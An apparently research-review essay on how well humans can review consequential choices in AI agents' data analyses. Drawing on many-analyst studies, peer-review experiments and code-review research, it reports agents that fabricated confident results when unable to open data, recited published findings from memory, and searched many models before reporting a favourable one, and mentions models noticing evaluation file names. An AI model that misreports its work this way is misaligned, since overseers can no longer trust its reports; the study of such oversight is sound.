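One dataset came from a study in which 29 human teams had disagreed about whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Another came from a randomized trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the hypothesis was that AI made them slower. The third came from American election surveys, which the agents used to test whether ideology and policy positions are more closely linked among people who watch more national TV news.

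The agents ran on four language models under five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one said the hypothesis was probably false, and one said it was probably true. The other two told the agent to look for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis, and the more extreme of these added that the user didn't care how.

An AI auditor then read the full record of each run, including every command and its output. It scored the work on 13 aspects, such as whether the method suited the data and whether the conclusion followed from the estimate. An analysis passed if the auditor found at most minor issues and the report contained all the required numbers. The auditor needed the full record because reports alone could mislead it. In early trials, some agents that couldn't open the data file wrote confident reports with invented results, and others recited the published soccer findings from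 memory.

The auditor passed 3,303 of the analyses, or 67%. It rejected 23% of the analyses done under neutral instructions and 57% of those done under the most extreme ones, so it caught much of the deliberate search for support. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts by hand and found no major disagreements.

The analyses that passed still reached opposite conclusions. In the election data, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. The share that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most skeptical ones, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 points in the programming trial. These gaps probably overstate how much honest analysts would differ, since one side was told to find support.

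The choices behind the gaps were ordinary and varied by dataset. In the programming trial, confirmation-seeking agents removed outliers much more often. In the election data, they tended to ignore the survey weights, which correct for how the survey chose its participants. In the soccer data, the main difference was in how agents calculated the uncertainty of their estimates.

An auditor can't reject an analysis just for removing outliers, because competent researchers often do it. The auditor scored whether an agent had tested its own main choices, but it didn't rerun the analysis with different choices. A pass therefore meant that the agent's choices were defensible, but equally defensible ones might have reversed the answer.

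More detailed instructions reduced the disagreement. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's written description of its soccer analysis and let them deviate where they saw reason to, the estimates clustered around that team's result. The remaining variation came from choices left out of the description.

### How many choices an analysis contains

In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) counted the choices in 204 of the AI analyses of the soccer data, all by the same model, and in the 19 analyses by human teams that had published a script. Language models went through the code line by line and marked each decision. They grouped decisions that amounted to the same action into "options", and options for the same question into "forks". For example, one fork is what to do with players whose skin-tone rating is missing.

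The 223 analyses contained 3,946 decisions, or about 18 each, which reduced to 777 options at 317 forks. The number of forks is approximate, because repeating the last stage on identical input gave anywhere from 281 to 317, and the method tends to keep similar forks separate. Only about 40 forks came up in more than ten analyses, and the same ones appeared when the researchers rebuilt the map from scratch.

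Balaji and colleagues call a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and they split enough over the answer. They measure the split with the "effective number of options":

1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares of each option)

If half the analyses choose one option and half another, the effective number of options is 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25), or 2. If 90% choose the same option, it is only about 1.2. Never reaching the fork counted as a separate option. Seventeen forks met the cutoff of 1.5.

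A reviewer can manage seventeen pivotal forks, but a pivotal fork isn't necessarily consequential, because analysts can split evenly over a choice that barely affects the result. They can also all choose the same bad option, such as a revealing file name, and then the fork doesn't look contested.

Someone who read only the reports could have recovered about 64% of the decisions in the AI agents' code and about 53% of those in the human teams' code. When a report did mention a decision, the description matched the code 92% of the time for the AI agents and 85% for the human teams.

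Between 7% and 9% of the decisions were silent, meaning the text never mentioned them. A reader of the AI reports couldn't recover a much larger share, 36%, presumably because the reports mentioned some decisions too vaguely to reconstruct them. The silent share is uncertain because it roughly doubled when the researchers had a different model match the code to the text, and they don't know which model was more accurate.

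If the same rates applied to the 40 choices in the deception experiment, three or four would be silent, and someone who read only the agent's report would be unable to reconstruct about 14. Reading the code would let them reconstruct any choice that is visible in it.

Some choices don't appear in the code either. Balaji and colleagues found agents that had tried several analyses in code they didn't submit. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, measured how much this kind of search can matter. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief, for example that immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told it to analyze the data rigorously, without asking for any particular result. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds, then picked one to report.

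In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same average results. The gap grew from round to round, and again when they picked their final model. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection to attitudes. A reviewer who received only the final script would see one reasonable model, without the other 99 or any sign that the agent had stopped searching when it was satisfied.

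An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reported analyses. Human experts read summaries of a sample of 40, and in 78% of cases most of those who read the summary agreed that the analysis had no major error.

### Predicting the result from the choices

If a few choices determined an analysis's result, we should be able to predict the result from those choices. Balaji and colleagues tried this with the AI analyses of the soccer data, fitting a statistical model to some of the analyses and testing it on the others. The table gives the R² for the analyses used for testing, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

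| What the model predicted | From the 17 pivotal forks | From a wider set of 36 forks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the analysis supported the hypothesis | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| The estimate divided by its standard error | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| The size of the effect | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| The width of the confidence interval | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The 17 forks helped a little in predicting the verdict and hardly at all in predicting the effect size. Adding rarer choices that might still matter, such as dropping a sensitive control variable, which only 22 analyses did, didn't improve the predictions much.

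Analyses by people have been even harder to predict. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Every participant became a coauthor whatever they found, which removed the usual reason to prefer a striking result. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of their 89 conclusions, supported it in 23, and judged in the other 12 that the data couldn't test it.

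The organizers examined all 1,261 statistical models the teams submitted and identified 166 decisions. They then tested how well the 107 decisions made by at least three teams explained the differences in the results. Together with other features of the research design, these decisions accounted for 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. The teams' expertise and beliefs added at most 1.2%, and about 95% remained unexplained. Breznau and colleagues suspect that much of the unexplained variation came from decisions so small that the researchers didn't notice making them.

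Part of the 95% may reflect the difficulty of the statistics. With only 71 teams reporting numbers, the organizers couldn't include many decisions at once, let alone their combinations. Even so, they had each team's code and far more time than a reviewer would, and they couldn't explain most of the differences in results.

Miao and colleagues got a much better prediction from the same kind of survey data. Their agents produced 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that passed review. A classifier used only the choices made in each analysis to predict whether its estimate was positive or negative. Given one randomly picked analysis of each kind, it correctly identified which was which 92% of the time.

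The most obvious reason is that the classifier had many more examples to learn from. It also had an easier task, since it predicted only the sign of the estimate, and the agents' choices varied along a short list of dimensions. Many of the analyses were agents' revisions of their earlier ones, so the classifier may sometimes have been tested on near copies of its training examples. Still, the result counts against the idea that the effects of choices are purely random. Analyses that measured immigration as the number of immigrants already in a country had a strong tendency to produce negative estimates, while those that used the number arriving tended to produce positive ones.

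But the classifier learned this from thousands of finished analyses. Before those existed, a reader would have had to guess, and plausible guesses can be wrong. For example, one agent with a pro-immigration belief got negative estimates from its first models, attributed them to differences between countries, and planned to add country fixed effects. These remove stable differences between countries and leave only changes within each one. Across all the analyses, country fixed effects made a positive estimate somewhat less likely, but a suspicious reviewer might have thought the agent was adding them to get one.

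A human expert has knowledge that a classifier lacks, and might do better than these models with far fewer examples. None of these studies asked experts to predict the effect of a choice before anyone had tried the alternative, so they provide only indirect evidence about how well people can predict it by reading the code.

### How small details decided a comparison

In a well-documented case from reinforcement learning, choices that looked minor changed a conclusion. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its "policy". If one training step changes the policy too much, the data that justified the step no longer applies, so researchers look for ways to keep the steps small.

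An algorithm called TRPO sets an explicit limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one. Its successor, PPO, uses a simpler method called clipping. PPO divides the probability of an action under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Once this ratio leaves a narrow range around 1, pushing it further usually doesn't raise the score that training maximizes. PPO earned higher rewards than TRPO, and researchers widely credited clipping for the improvement.

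Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared the code of PPO and TRPO in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. The standard version of PPO contained nine further details that its paper had barely described or left out, and that the TRPO versions used for comparison lacked. For example, it rescaled the rewards, set the network's starting weights in a particular way, and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training.

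To see whether these details mattered, Engstrom and colleagues switched four of them on and off in every combination, giving 16 versions of PPO. They trained each version with five random seeds on two simulated walking tasks. They also searched for the best learning rate for each version, because a rate that suits one version can make another perform poorly. Three of the four details had a significant effect on the reward.

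They then compared PPO without the details, and TRPO with similar ones, against the usual versions. Made-up scores show why this was necessary:

| | Without the details | With the details |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 50 | 75 |
| PPO | 55 | 80 |

The other two cells show that the algorithm accounts for only 5 points of the 30-point gap between TRPO without the details (50) and PPO with them (80), and the details account for 25. The original comparison used only those last two cases, so the whole gap appeared to come from the algorithm. In the real results, too, the details affected the reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did, and they accounted for most of PPO's advantage. The conclusion that clipping made PPO better therefore depended on details that hardly anyone had thought worth writing down.

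The code was public, so anyone could have found the nine details by reading it. It would have been harder to guess which mattered. Engstrom and colleagues tested four of them. One applies clipping to another part of the algorithm, so a reader who believed in clipping might have expected it to be important, but it was the only one of the four for which they didn't report a significant effect.

A careful reader can work out that nothing in the formula prevents the first step of each update from being too large. The new policy is identical to the old one at that point, so every ratio is exactly 1 and the step is the same as it would be without clipping. Reading doesn't show how large the steps turn out to be, or how much of the reward depends on that.

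### Seeds, limits and scoring rules

Researchers who test language models face similar choices. They have to word the prompt, set a limit on answer length, and write a rule for extracting the final answer from the text. They also choose how many times to run the test, since a model's answer to the same question usually varies between runs.

Suppose a team compares two models on a test of 30 math questions and runs each model once. Even if the models are equally good, each with a 50% chance of getting any question right, their scores will differ by at least three questions, or ten percentage points, about half the time. An experienced reader will see from the code that each model was run only once and object, but can't tell from it which model was lucky. Averaging 16 runs of each model would reduce the typical gap to a quarter of its size.

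A limit on the length of answers can be more misleading, because its effect doesn't average out. Suppose model A would get 70% of a set of math questions right and model B 60%. The agent writing the test sensibly limits answers to 4,000 tokens (word fragments) in case a model never stops. Model A tends to reason at length, so a fifth of its answers are cut off before they state a result, and the scoring rule marks them wrong. If the limit affects easy and hard questions equally, model A's score drops to 0.8 × 70%, or 56%. Model B writes short answers and keeps its 60%, so the team concludes that B is better at math.

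The limit is a single number in a settings file. Reading the code doesn't show whether it is harmless or reverses the conclusion, because that depends on how long the answers are. A reviewer who had the saved answers could spot the problem in a few seconds by counting the ones without a result. To find out what model A's score should have been, they would have to rerun the test with a higher limit.

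### When the reader has to run the alternative

Someone who understands the code perfectly may still not know whether a choice changes the result, because the effect depends on the data, the model and the other choices. To find out, they have to run the experiment with the alternative. The person who made the choice may never have done that, since they only had to pick something reasonable.

The price of a run varies enormously. In the study by Miao and colleagues, an additional analysis of the immigration data cost about 1.6 cents, and the entire collection cost about $100. At that price, it makes little sense for a reviewer to spend ten minutes guessing the effect of a control variable. Engstrom and colleagues had to train new agents for every version, so they could test only four of the nine details in full. Testing all nine would have required 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, versions and, with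 five seeds each, 2,560 trained agents for one task, not counting any search for the right learning rates.

Testing one choice at a time takes much less work than testing every combination, since nine details would need only nine additional versions. But it can miss choices that matter only in combination. Such combinations seem to be common, since no single choice in the immigration analyses fully separated the positive estimates from the negative ones.

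Somebody also has to think of an alternative before anyone can run it. In *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), 48 people with some training in statistics reviewed AI-generated analyses and described what they would try next. Only six named a specific different model or control variable. Another ten or so wanted to change the model or the controls but didn't say how. One of them found it hard to think of other methods "off the top of my head". When participants saw only one analysis, the researchers chose the one with the highest or lowest result out of nine reasonable analyses, and many participants moved their own estimates toward that result. More experienced analysts might have been more critical, but the participants did have the code and an explanation of each step.

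### Effects an expert can predict at once

An expert reviewer can dismiss many choices as soon as they read them, without a rerun, because they already know what those choices do. For example, recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars changes the size of a regression coefficient but not its statistical significance. The random seed doesn't matter in a calculation that involves no randomness.

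Experts can also predict some effects that do matter. In the soccer analyses, the choice of how to calculate standard errors contributed most to predicting the verdict, nearly three times as much as the next choice. The same player appears in many rows of the data, paired with different referees. If an analyst treats these rows as independent, the standard error usually comes out too small, as also happens when code duplicates observations. Analysts can correct this by "clustering" the rows by player.

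A statistician who sees that the code doesn't cluster knows which way the result is likely to be off. They can even estimate by how much. If each player has *m* rows, and two rows for the same player have a correlation of ρ after accounting for everything else in the model, the standard error should be larger by a factor of about:

√(1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

With 30 rows per player and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is √2.45, or about 1.57. An estimate that was 2.8 standard errors from zero would then be about 1.8 standard errors away, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The statistician can calculate this from the number of rows per player and the correlation, without rerunning the regression, although rerunning it with clustering would take only a moment.

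The most influential known choice in that dataset was also one of the easiest to check, because statisticians have studied the problem for decades and have a formula for it. But nobody has a similar formula for how a deception rate changes when the judge's prompt becomes a little stricter, or how a scheming score changes when the file has a different name.

The difference has a large effect on the cost of the check. Checking the deception experiment took 340 minutes, with a rerun for each of the eight flagged choices. If the reviewer could predict the effect of five of the eight, they would save five reruns of 15 minutes each and finish in 265 minutes. If they couldn't tell from the code which choices were harmless, and so had to think through and rerun all 40, the check would take:

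60 + (40 × 2) + (40 × (10 + 15)) = 1,140 minutes

That is nearly three times the 400 minutes it would take to make the choices.

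## Whether expert peer reviewers catch consequential choices

Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested whether peer review changes results when the reviewers have just analyzed the same data themselves. These reviewers have already decided which people to include and how to handle missing values, so they know where many of the choices are and should quickly see where a colleague's differ from their own.

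### One question, answered three times

The 146 research teams in the study estimated the effect of being eligible for DACA on whether Mexican-born immigrants worked full time. DACA, an American program that began in 2012, let some immigrants who had arrived as children work legally, without fear of deportation, for two years at a time. Most participants had a PhD, and two-thirds were university faculty.

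Each team did the task three times. The first time, the organizers specified the survey and described the eligibility rules, but left the rest open. The second time, they also fixed the research design. Teams had to compare the change in full-time work among eligible people aged 26 to 30 in June 2012 with the change among people aged 31 to 35 who met every requirement except the age limit. The third time, the organizers kept that design and supplied a dataset they had already cleaned, with both groups marked. If fixing a choice brought the estimates closer together, that choice had probably been a source of disagreement.

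The table measures the teams' disagreement by the interquartile range, which is the width of the range containing the middle half of their answers. Estimates with smaller standard errors get more weight in the first two rows.

| | Free design | Fixed design | Fixed design, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the estimates (percentage points) | 1.2 to 4.3 | 1.8 to 5.8 | 3.6 to 6.0 |
| Interquartile range of the estimates | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
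| Interquartile range of the sample sizes | 295,187 | 29,144 | about 0 |
| Teams reporting a statistically significant effect | 78% | 60% | 64% |

Fixing the design made the samples much more alike, but the estimates varied more. Huntington-Klein and Portner attribute this largely to teams that didn't follow the design exactly. Fewer than a third of teams reproduced the definition of the eligible group in every detail. For example, the program required people to have arrived before their 16th birthday, but 21 teams also included those who arrived at 16. A few teams' code selected non-veterans instead of veterans, perhaps because the survey uses 1 for non-veterans and 2 for veterans. These were bugs, since the design specified whom to include. Teams that followed the definition exactly tended to get larger estimates, like those in the third task.

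With cleaned data, the estimates were then closer together than at the start. Huntington-Klein and Portner conclude that data cleaning is a major source of disagreement, and that economists examine it much less than research designs. But the fall in the variance of the estimates wasn't statistically significant. The standard deviation, which is very sensitive to extreme values, stayed at roughly 10 percentage points in all three tasks. The organizers had also mistakenly omitted one eligibility rule from the first task, so the first two tasks differed in more than the design.

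Even when all the teams had the same data and design, about a third still didn't find a statistically significant effect, so there were choices left for a reviewer to question.

### What the reviews changed

After each task, the organizers randomly assigned two-thirds of the researchers to peer review and left the others as a comparison group. The reviewed researchers were paired, and each read the other's survey answers about methods and results, along with a short write-up that usually included a table of estimates. They then wrote an assessment as if for a journal, without knowing whose work it was. Afterward, everyone in both groups could revise their work.

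The reviews had no detectable effect on the results. In the next task, the estimates of reviewed and unreviewed researchers were about equally spread out. Huntington-Klein and Portner also checked whether people moved toward their own reviewer. Reviewed pairs converged more than unreviewed pairs after the first task but less after the second.

However, the reviews in this study had little chance to affect the researchers' work. Revision was optional, and fewer than 30 researchers revised their work in any one task. Huntington-Klein and Portner compare the reviews to seminar comments, which a speaker can ignore, whereas journals usually require authors to respond to reviewers.

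With so few revisions, they looked mainly at the next task, where the instructions had changed. Suppose a reviewer convinces a colleague after the first task that their comparison group is badly chosen. In the second task, the colleague has to use the organizers' comparison group, so the good advice makes no difference. Advice about data cleaning after the second task would also make no difference, because the third task came with clean data.

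The sample was also fairly small for detecting a change in spread. Only about 50 researchers went unreviewed after each task, and a few extreme estimates can account for most of the variance in a group that size. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a round of optional comments doesn't bring results much closer together, but weaker evidence about whether the reviewers noticed the choices that mattered.

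### Why the finance teams converged

In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test the same hypotheses on the same financial data and found that peer feedback reduced disagreement. They called the variation between teams, which ordinary standard errors leave out, "nonstandard errors" and measured it with the interquartile range. Menkveld reports in the blog post *Nonstandard Errors II* (2022) that the stages of peer feedback reduced this variation by almost 50%.

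The results probably differ partly because the finance teams revised the same analysis after each stage, so a criticism they accepted could change their estimate immediately. The economists could also revise their analysis, but most chose not to. For those who didn't, a criticism could only affect the next task, which had new instructions.

Besides receiving criticism, the finance teams at one stage saw the five papers that reviewers had rated highest, so a team could copy a method even if no one had found fault with its own. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) reran these stages with 150 AI agents. Written reviews barely changed the disagreement, while the top-rated reports reduced it sharply, mostly because agents imitated them. Human teams may have been less ready to imitate, but imitation could explain some of their convergence too.

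The finance study also had no unreviewed comparison group. Teams that return to an analysis several times will find some of their own mistakes, and in a before-and-after comparison those corrections look like effects of the feedback. Huntington-Klein and Portner avoided this problem by using random assignment.

Even if feedback caused the whole reduction, it may not have caught bad choices, because teams can agree on a bad one. Suppose ten teams run the deception experiment. Six count refusals as honest answers and four exclude them. After reading each other's work, the four switch to the majority's method. All ten now agree, but if the team that commissioned the experiment wanted to know how often the model deceives people when it does answer, excluding refusals was the right choice.

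### Review scores and unusual results

If reviewers can recognize bad choices, the analyses they rate highly should agree with each other more than the ones they rate poorly. Menkveld found this pattern in finance, where an increase of one standard deviation in a paper's rating went with 33.3% less disagreement. Results also varied 25% less for each standard deviation increase in how easily they could be reproduced from a team's code.

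Reviewers might prefer conventional methods, though. Papers that use the same conventional method tend to get similar results, whether or not it is the best one for the question.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues had 29 teams use the same data to test whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. At least two other analysts reviewed each team's methods before knowing the results. The final estimates still ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, meaning almost three times the odds. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. Peer ratings of the analyses' quality did not explain the differences in the estimates.

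A later many-analyst study in ecology and evolutionary biology gave reviewers the code and data for each analysis as well as a written description. At least four people rated each analysis's methods from 0 to 100. Huntington-Klein and Portner cite this study as evidence that review scores do not necessarily predict which analyses will produce outlying results. Access to the code may therefore not be enough for reviewers to catch consequential choices, although reviewers who have the code don't always read it.

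An outlying result can also be the correct one. If most analysts forget to cluster their standard errors, the one who remembers will report an unusually wide confidence interval and deserves a high score. Each score also covers the whole analysis, so a reviewer who spots one consequential choice in otherwise careful work may take off only a few points. The ecology result therefore doesn't prove that reviewers overlooked the choices that mattered, but it suggests that a research team couldn't use overall scores to decide which of its results to examine more closely.

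### Errors planted in manuscripts

Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* by planting errors in manuscripts, including flaws in how a trial had assigned patients to treatments. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of automated research, reports that the 522 people who completed the first review found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors, or 29%. Short training helped only modestly. The survey also cites a meta-analysis of randomized trials, in which measures aimed at reviewers improved review quality by 0.20 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect.

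The 29% may understate what the reviewers could have found. A journal reviewer's main job is to recommend whether to publish, and someone who has found two fatal flaws may see no need to look for seven more. Reviewers can also notice a problem and leave it out of their report. Still, the imaginary reviewer of the deception experiment had a 70% chance of catching each bad choice. With a 29% chance of catching each one, that reviewer would catch all three only about 2% of the time.

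Journals usually ask several people to review a paper. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, at least one of them would find it about 64% of the time, and together they would find all three errors in about 26% of cases. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because some errors are easier to see than others and reviewers would tend to find the same ones.

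Some evidence suggests that reviewers have particular trouble with implementation. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI agents' and graduate students' reviews of 72 data-analysis projects from a course. The AI reviewers caught technical errors in implementation that the students often overlooked. The students were better at interpreting the statistics and suggesting how to improve the models. The students had less experience than most journal reviewers, but journal reviewers often have less access to the code.

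Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so it is unclear how much work sorting the real errors from the rest would take.

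A silent decision is also missing from the write-up. Human reviewers may notice when a paper leaves out something that papers in their field always report, such as the number of participants. But no reviewer expects a paper to say what the researchers named their files, so leaving that out wouldn't make anyone suspicious.

Experts would also mostly agree that planted errors are mistakes. But an expert reviewing a paper might use the same threshold for deceptiveness in their own work, and would then have little reason to object to it, even if another reasonable threshold would reverse the paper's conclusion. Reviewers therefore probably catch choices of this kind less often than they catch planted errors.

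### Unseen, accepted or ignored

A consequential choice can get through expert review because the reviewers didn't see it, because they thought it was defensible, or because they objected and the author changed nothing.

In ordinary journal review, reviewers can't see many of the choices. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes AI agents that tried to reproduce a published study and couldn't match some of its numbers. Four decisions about the sample appeared only in the original researchers' code, not in the article or its supplement. One concerned household income, where the value 999,996 means that the person gave no answer. An analyst who takes it literally gives those people an income of almost a million. The agents' samples differed by up to about 1,000 respondents, depending on how they resolved the four decisions.

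Gao and Xiao had AI agents test alternative choices in ten studies from a leading management journal. The published articles mostly didn't mention the choices that were best able to overturn their conclusions, so a reviewer who had only the manuscript would have had to guess that these choices existed. In five of the ten studies, the researchers said a result was robust, but their own data didn't support this.

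The economists who reviewed each other's DACA estimates could see more, because they had the teams' survey answers and had just worked with the second task's definition themselves. Huntington-Klein and Portner read the teams' code to find departures from that definition, but an earlier version of their paper used the survey answers instead and found departures at similar rates.

Reviewers could also have noticed that something was wrong by comparing their number of observations with their partner's. This would have taken a few seconds, though finding the line of code responsible would have taken longer. Two people who follow the same definition should end up with nearly the same number. In the third task, where the organizers applied the definition, almost everyone had about 17,400 observations. In the second, the middle half of the teams had between 19,000 and 48,000. If a reviewer had 19,000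 and their partner had 48,000, at least one of them had probably departed from the instructions.

Other choices were visible but hard to object to. Across 435 submissions, the economists used 333 different sets of control variables, and 64% of submissions had a set that nobody else used. A reviewer who objected to every set that differed from their own would have objected to nearly every analysis. Letting these differences pass was mostly reasonable, because the choice of variables had little effect on the estimates in this study.

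How an analyst included a variable seemed to matter more. Estimates averaged 5.8 percentage points when analysts assumed that the chance of working full time changes by the same amount with each year of age, and 2.4 points when they let each age have its own level. A few extreme estimates may explain part of the gap. Both methods are common, and "we controlled for age" describes either one, so a reviewer who reads it has no obvious reason to ask which method the analyst used or to expect that the other would give a different answer.

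Experts may also accept choices because they underestimate how much those choices affect the results. Menkveld and colleagues found that participants underestimated how much results would vary across teams. A reviewer who thinks that most reasonable analyses would give about the same answer has little reason to ask for a different analysis.

For people who review an AI agent's work, the least worrying explanation is that the economists ignored their reviewers' objections. The economists could disregard a comment and still get paid. An agent told to "exclude the refusals" will normally do so, and the reviewer can reject the pull request until it does. If the reviewers made many good objections that their colleagues ignored, the study is weak evidence against having people check an agent's choices.

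The final estimates don't show which explanation is right. To find out, someone would have to track each consequential choice through the review. Suppose a set of analyses contains 100 such choices, and 40 of them don't appear in the materials reviewers receive. The reviewers question 15 of the other 60, and the authors change five. Someone who looks only at the results sees that review changed 5% of the choices, but not how many of the rest were missing from the materials and how many the reviewers could have questioned but didn't.

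If authors had to act on every objection, the number of choices fixed would rise from 5 to 15. If the reviewers could also see the 40 hidden choices, and questioned a quarter of them as they did with the visible ones, it would rise to 25. The reviewers would have seen and accepted the other 75.

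## Whether spotting a choice takes the expertise of making it

The economists who reviewed each other's DACA estimates had just done the same task themselves. A team that delegates experiments to AI agents can't always find such a reviewer. The person who asked for an experiment may understand the research question well but have never trained a model or written a scoring rule. If only people who could have built the experiment can spot its bad choices, even a ten-minute check is a burden, because few people on the team can do it.

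### Knowledge that the code leaves out

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur argued that programmers mainly produce an understanding of how a program handles some part of the world, and that the code and documentation are secondary. A programmer who has this understanding, which Naur called a "theory", can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, why it is written as it is, and how to change it without spoiling the rest. He thought no document could fully convey a theory, because having one depends on seeing similarities between situations, and those similarities can't be reduced to rules.

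One of his examples is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can carry out. One group had written a good compiler, and another wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the code, full documentation and design notes, and it sent its proposals to the original group for review. In several major cases, the proposals didn't use features that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. Instead, they relied on patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The original programmers saw this "instantly" and suggested simpler solutions that fit the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's help, and after about ten years, the many additions had made the original structure ineffective.

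Naur also explained why alternatives are hard to see. To call a program simple, a programmer has to compare it with other programs that do the same thing, and these "exist only as possibilities in the programmer's understanding". The same is true of an experiment. The code for the deception experiment contains a line that counts refusals as honest answers, but no line that excludes them. A reviewer who has never thought about refusals has nothing to compare the existing line with, and will probably read it as routine.

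Wentworth argues that people without the relevant expertise don't know which questions to ask, whether they are judging experts or buying household goods. For example, somebody who can't program can see whether an app works, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could understand its code well enough to fix it.

Naur's cases come from his own experience and from people he knew, and he measured nothing. The compiler story also partly supports the view that checking takes little effort. The original programmers saw in a moment what the other group had missed while working on the design, though they had done the laborious part years before, when they wrote the compiler.

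Reviewers can reuse part of their expertise from one check to the next, so the learning time per check depends on how many checks they do. Suppose someone spends 200 hours learning how deception experiments go wrong. If they then review ten experiments, the learning adds 20 hours to each check, but if they review 100, it adds only two.

### Finding flaws in work one couldn't have done

People sometimes find mistakes in work they couldn't have produced. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions never share a color. Percy Heawood found a flaw in it in 1890, though he couldn't prove the theorem either, and nobody did until 1976. Because a proof needs every step to hold, Heawood only had to find one that failed. Still, mathematicians had accepted Kempe's proof for eleven years, so the flaw can't have been easy to see.

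Psychologists have also long known that recognizing something is usually easier than recalling it. Someone who can't remember an actor's name may pick it out of a list. Similarly, a researcher who would never have thought of refusals can have a sensible opinion about them once a colleague asks.

A reviewer may recognize a line that caused trouble in an earlier project, such as one that merges two tables without checking for duplicates. But if the problem is that the code leaves out a better option, the reviewer has to recall that option themselves. That seems hard even with the code at hand, since few of the people who reviewed analyses for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues named a specific alternative.

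Narrow expertise can make up for some of this, because the same problems come up in many fields. If a paper reports that 20 people gave whole-number ratings with an average of 3.47, a reader who knows nothing about the subject can tell that something is wrong, because the average of 20 whole numbers must be a multiple of 0.05. An analyst who has worked with survey data will check the incomes for codes such as 999,996, whatever the survey is about. A statistician can see that an analysis of red cards should cluster its rows by player without knowing soccer.

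The expertise needed to spot a choice may be quite different from the expertise needed to write the code. A statistician who reviewed the deception experiment would probably object if the agent had trained the model only once, since the result might be due to chance, but might not consider that a model could read the names of the files around it. To be suspicious of `scheming_test.py`, a reviewer has to know how AI models behave in tests, but hardly needs to know how to program. A safety researcher who has never written an evaluation could catch the problem even if an excellent programmer missed it.

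### Experience with the code

Czerwonka and colleagues argued from their experience at Microsoft that effective review requires people with specific skills. Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, studied which reviewers at Microsoft make useful comments. They asked seven developers to rate 145 comments on their own code, labeled another 844 comments themselves, and trained a classifier on the labels. The classifier relied mostly on whether the author had later changed the code within one line of the comment, and it misclassified one comment in six. They then applied it to about 1.5 million comments from five projects.

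When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32% to 37% of their comments were useful, compared with 65% to 71% for people who had reviewed it before. The share rose until about the fifth review and then leveled off at 70% to 80%. New employees also made a larger share of useful comments over time, with most of the improvement in their first year at the company.

This fits Naur's view that reviewers need an understanding they can't get from a first look at the code, but the reviewers didn't need to have written the code to get it. A few earlier reviews seem to have been enough, and developers who had changed a file ten times did no better than those who had changed it once. Reviewers from other teams did slightly better than members of the author's own team in all five projects, although the difference was too small to matter much.

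When an agent builds an experiment from scratch, every file is new, so no reviewer has worked with the code before. If the figures from Microsoft apply here, about two-thirds of the review comments won't be useful. Later versions should be easier to review if the same person reviews them and the agent doesn't rewrite everything between versions.

Bosu and colleagues measured the share of review comments that were useful, not the share of problems that reviewers found. A first-time reviewer could therefore make many pointless comments and still find more problems than a cautious colleague.

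Their definition of "useful" may also undervalue newcomers' comments. The developers they interviewed didn't consider questions about the implementation useful, and words such as "why" and "how" were more common in comments labeled not useful. But a newcomer who asks why refusals count as honest answers may be the first to notice that there was a choice.

*What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers* (Turzo and Bosu, 2023), a later study of open-source software, only partly supports this. Turzo and Bosu labeled 2,500 comments from Nova, a large cloud-computing project, and scored the usefulness of each kind of comment using ratings from a survey of developers. Reviewers who had contributed more code to the project made more useful comments and raised fewer false alarms. But usefulness was not significantly associated with having reviewed the file before or having written more of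 it.

The two studies' results may differ because they scored comments differently. At Microsoft, a comment about a misspelled name and one about a serious bug both counted as useful, while Turzo and Bosu scored the comment about the bug higher. Their model explained very little of the variation (R² = 0.026), so a reviewer's record poorly predicts whether any single comment will be useful. Questions were rated more favorably in their survey than at Microsoft, with most respondents considering them useful.

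Turzo and Bosu also found that comments were less useful when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work. They suspect that such pairs trade favors, which isn't a concern with an AI agent. But if people also look less closely at work they are used to, a researcher who reviews the same agent's work every day could have the same problem.

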